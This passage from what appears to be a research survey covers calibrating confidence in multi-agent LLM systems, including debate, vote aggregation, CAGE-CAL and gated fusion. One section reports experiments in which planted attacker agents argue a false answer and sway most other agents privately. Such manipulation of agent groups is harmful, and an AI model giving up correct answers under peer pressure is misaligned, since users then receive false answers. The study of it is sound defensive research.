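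Confidence from before the debate scored better on AUARC than confidence from afterwards on four of the five sets. The exception was MMLU, where debate improved the answers. Much of the change in AUARC follows from the change in accuracy. The Brier scores, which Elahi and colleagues calculated after rescaling each system's confidence, changed much less. On the two stance-detection sets, they stayed level or improved slightly although accuracy fell by six to eight points, so debate harmed the answers on these tasks more than it harmed the confidence in them.

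Recorded judgments can also help the group. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents from nine models made decisions independently and then saw ambiguous public signals from their peers. The signals could lead agents to abandon reliable judgments for an outcome that the group had not privately supported. One test then disclosed the recorded decisions to see whether the agents recovered. Disclosure gives an agent its peers' independent opinions, which are the kind of evidence that should influence its judgment.

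### Asking in private

If models gave in to other agents only to please an audience, asking them privately might be enough to avoid the distortion. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, tested this in discussions among ten copies of a model, where one or three copies argued for the same false answer to a factual question. After each of 16 rounds, the researchers asked each of the remaining agents for its answer in a separate call that the group couldn't see.

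Without an attacker, 0.6% of the agents ended with the false answer. With one attacker 44.8% did, and with three 60.5% did, averaged over six models and three sets of questions. Privacy revealed more error, not less. With three attackers, agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. A program that read only the discussion would have missed most of the damage. (Another language model labeled the messages, and it may have overlooked some implicit endorsements.)

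The researchers had privately asked agents to draw on both their knowledge and the discussion, so a false answer might only have summarized what the group said. They therefore returned to the saved conversations and asked each agent for its own view. The share of false answers in the final round fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. Hiding which of the earlier messages were the agent's own made no further difference.

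Asking a model privately removes the audience but leaves the other agents' messages in its context. In these experiments, an answer from before the discussion would have been much better, because only 0.2% of the agents started with the false answer. GPT-OSS-120B initially answered 85% of one question set correctly but, with three attackers present, ended with the false answer on 80% of those questions. HY3 initially answered just as many correctly and lost only 25% of them. The experiments recorded answers but not confidence, so it is unclear whether privately stated confidence would have fallen when an agent gave up a correct answer.

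### When evidence from several agents can be added up

Even perfect individual ratings don't determine how confident a group should be. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey, state the condition for simple addition. Let $Y=1$ mean that the proposed answer is right, and let $v_1,\dots,v_m$ be the votes of $m$ agents. If the votes are independent once the truth is fixed, then

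$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid v_1,\dots,v_m)}{P(Y=0\mid v_1,\dots,v_m)} = \log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\frac{P(v_j\mid Y=1)}{P(v_j\mid Y=0)}$$

The first term on the right is the starting log odds, and each agent adds its evidence to it. Independence "once the truth is fixed" means that, among questions where the answer is right, knowing one agent's vote doesn't help predict another's, and the same is true among questions where the answer is wrong. Good agents will still agree often, because their votes all depend on the truth.

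The formula adds evidence, not confidence levels. Suppose an event has a base rate of 20%, and two forecasters with independent information each put it at 50%. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds by 16, to 4:1, or 80%. Adding the log odds of the two 50% forecasts would give 50%, because doing so counts the low base rate twice.

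Lin and colleagues add that counting votes is enough only if all the agents are equally reliable, and that otherwise it matters who voted for what. Communication usually breaks the independence condition, and the vote count is then not very informative unless we know something about how the votes came about.

In a small example, five agents answer a question with four options. Each agent, judging alone, is right 60% of the time and picks each of the three wrong options 13.3% of the time. Four agents choose A and one chooses B, so A's vote share is 80%.

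If all five judged independently, A is right with a probability of

$$\frac{0.6^4 \times 0.133}{0.6^4 \times 0.133 + 0.6 \times 0.133^4 + 2 \times 0.133^5} \approx 98\%$$

The last two terms in the denominator cover the cases where B or one of the options nobody chose is right. The vote share understates confidence here because independent agents rarely make the same mistake.

Now suppose that three of the agents choosing A simply copied the fourth. The group then contains only two opinions, one for A and one for B, and the probability is

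$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.133}{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.133 + 2 \times 0.133^2} \approx 41\%$$

The same 80% of the votes deserves 98% confidence in one group and 41% in the other.

### CAGE-CAL

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, found both kinds of error in groups built from four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five styles of prompt. The agents answered alone or communicated in one of four patterns: a debate in which each agent read all the others, a chain in which each read all those before it, a hub in which one agent read the others' answers, and a tree in which answers passed upward. The vote share understated the group's accuracy when the agents worked alone on school mathematics, but overstated it when they answered questions about common misconceptions in a chain.

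The chain shows that communication can change what votes mean with little effect on how many are right. On the misconception questions, 31.7% of the answers that were right when agents worked alone became wrong, and 9.5% of the wrong ones became right. Because most answers were wrong to begin with, individual accuracy still rose by 0.6 points.

CAGE-CAL, the method proposed in the paper, estimates the probability that the group's most common answer is right. It works in four steps.

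1. The same agents answer the question twice, once with communication and once without.
2. A program represents each run as a graph with one node per agent. A node holds the agent's token-level confidence, an encoding of its answer and whether it sided with the majority. Links between nodes record who could read whom and how often two agents were right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. Further links join agents that share a model family, a prompt style, an answer or a channel of communication.
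3. A neural network turns each graph into a list of numbers. Subtracting one list from the other gives a measure of how communication changed the group.
4. A small classifier uses both lists and their difference to estimate the probability that the group's answer is right. Its training data are questions with known answers.

In the example with five agents, the run with communication produced four votes for A, but the run without it would probably have produced scattered answers. CAGE-CAL learns from past questions how often an answer turns out to be right after such a change. It doesn't identify which votes were copied.

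The table compares it with simpler ways of scoring the same group answers, with results averaged over five question sets and all five ways of running the group.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 18.0 points | 0.728 |
| Vote share, corrected in bins | 7.0 points | 0.726 |
| A language model that rates the group's answer | 23.8 points | 0.706 |
| DiscoUQ-LLM, trained on features of the disagreement | 7.1 points | 0.735 |
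| CAGE-CAL | 5.6 points | 0.836 |

Correcting the vote share removes most of its calibration error, so CAGE-CAL is only slightly better calibrated than this much simpler method. CAGE-CAL's main advantage is in discrimination, because a correction that maps each vote share to a probability can't separate two groups with the same share, such as the two in the example.

The comparison between the two runs may not be what produces this gain. When Huang, Li and colleagues added the method's parts one at a time, the graph of the communicating group alone reached an AUROC of 0.813. Adding the run without communication raised it to 0.819, and adding the links for shared families, prompts, answers and channels raised it to 0.826. So most of the improvement over the vote share came from describing the communicating group in more detail.

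Some of the gain may also have come from recognizing hard questions. The largest gain was on BIG-Bench Hard, where the AUROC was 0.905, compared with 0.662 for the vote share. That benchmark mixes 23 kinds of task with different answer formats, and the graph encodes the answers. A network could therefore learn which kinds of task the agents tend to fail without learning anything about influence.

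The vote share's average calibration error was 18.0 points without communication, but fell to 14.6 after debate and rose to 19.5 in a chain. When independent agents make scattered mistakes, the vote share starts out lower than their accuracy, and some convergence can bring the two closer. Agreement among Bertalanič and Fortuna's identical agents, however, was already too high.

By itself, CAGE-CAL doesn't change the group's answer. The researchers also used its confidence to choose, for each question, among the answers from all five ways of running the group. This was 67.2% accurate, compared with 65.2% for the best single way, but it requires running the group five times.

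### Combining answers from before and after debate

Elahi and colleagues combine four answers, one from each of two models before debate and one from each afterwards. Their main protocol, confidence-gated fusion, first decides for each model which of its two answers to keep. The later answer replaces the earlier one only if the model's log odds rose by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\log\frac{c_{\text{after}}}{1-c_{\text{after}}} - \log\frac{c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}} > \tau$$

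For example, a rise from 70% to 90% is an increase of 1.35, so the protocol would accept the later answer with $\tau = 1$ but keep the earlier one with $\tau = 1.5$. Elahi and colleagues fit a separate threshold for each model on questions with known answers. This can allow for a model whose confidence rises after almost any debate, as it did in the teams that Pitre and colleagues studied. It can't help if confidence rises equally for right and wrong answers.

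The protocol then merges the two remaining answers. If they agree, it multiplies their odds. If they disagree, it picks the more confident answer and divides its odds by the other's. In both cases, it raises the result to the power $w$ to discount for shared evidence. The best $w$ had a median of 0.65 and was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. The table applies this discount to answers with 80% and 70% confidence.

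| | Treated as independent | With a discount of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| The answers agree | 90% | 81% |
| The answers disagree | 63% | 59% |

With the discount, agreement barely raises confidence above the surer model's 80%. In the experiments, the discount reduced the average calibration error from 11.2 to 6.3 points for stated confidence and from 10.0 to 5.5 points for token-level confidence.

In a second protocol, weighted stream voting, all four answers vote. Each vote counts in proportion to its log odds times a fitted weight for that model and stage. The next table gives results for stated confidence, averaged over the five question sets. Changes are relative to the better of the two models answering alone.

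| Method | AUARC | Accuracy (F1 score) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | – | – | 0.214 |
| Debate on every question | −1.8 | −3.6 | 0.214 |
| Debate only after disagreement | +1.7 | +1.0 | 0.209 |
| Weighted voting, four answers | +3.0 | +1.3 | 0.211 |
| Gated fusion | +4.7 | +1.2 | 0.202 |

The table omits simple majority voting because two agents that disagree always tie. The nearest comparison is a vote at the end of DebUnc, an earlier debate system in which agents see one another's uncertainty. That vote was on average 8.9 points less accurate than the better model alone. Elahi and colleagues also tried ConfMAD, which lost about as much accuracy as ordinary debate (3.4 points), although Lin and Hooi had found gains from it on other tasks.

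Gated fusion improved confidence without lowering accuracy, but the accuracy gains were small and uneven, coming mainly from the hate-speech and MMLU questions. Weighted voting did best on MMLU but lowered AUARC on both stance-detection sets.

Elahi and colleagues also fused only the two answers from before the debate, which worked significantly worse than including the later answers. Confidence from before exposure is therefore valuable, but discarding everything the models learned from each other loses useful information. Keeping only the gate, without merging the two models' answers, also worked worse.

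The discount is a single number for a given pair of models and task, so it corrects only for the average amount of shared evidence. It would reduce confidence by the same amount whether two agents reached the same answer separately or one persuaded the other. CAGE-CAL tries to distinguish these cases for each question, which is why it needs much more information.

### What each method requires

Which of these methods is possible often depends on the level of access to the model. The table also includes the methods from earlier sections, such as MTCal, which reads confidence from a model's hidden states, and SyRoUP, which corrects a model's confidence based on how sure the user was.

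| Method | Access to the model | Questions with known answers | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer shown as the user's | Text only | No | Impersonal wording |
| Several weighted estimates | Text only | No | Longer replies |
| Rating before exposure | Text only | No | A call before any other view arrives |
| Rating in a fresh context | Text only | No | A call without the conversation |
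| Rating in private | Text only | No | A separate call after each round |
| SyRoUP | Text or token probabilities | Yes | Past users like the future ones |
| Confidence composition | Text or token probabilities | Yes | Answers from before and after debate |
| CAGE-CAL | Token probabilities | Yes | A second run without communication |
| MTCal | Hidden states | Yes | Past conversations with objections |
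| BayesSFT and BayesDPO | Retraining | No | The model's own probability estimates |
| Debate training by Zhu and colleagues | Retraining | Yes | Practice debates with confidence scores |

When only the model's text is available, the most defensible methods are to ask for a confidence rating before the model sees other views and to ask for another in a fresh context, because both keep those views out of the prompt. The fresh-context prompt could also present the answer as the user's. None of these steps guarantees calibration, because a model can be badly overconfident before it sees any peers' views, as GPT-4o was on contested questions. Correcting that overconfidence requires questions with known answers, even when the model's text is all that is available.

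Those questions and the influence on the agents both have to resemble what the system will face. With a communication pattern missing from its training data, CAGE-CAL's average calibration error rose only from 5.6 to 6.6 points, while DiscoUQ-LLM's rose from 7.1 to 15.8. But one of CAGE-CAL's inputs is a label naming the question set, and the test used only sets that were also in its training data. Questions on a new subject would have no such label, and the record of which agents tend to fail together would come from questions on other subjects.
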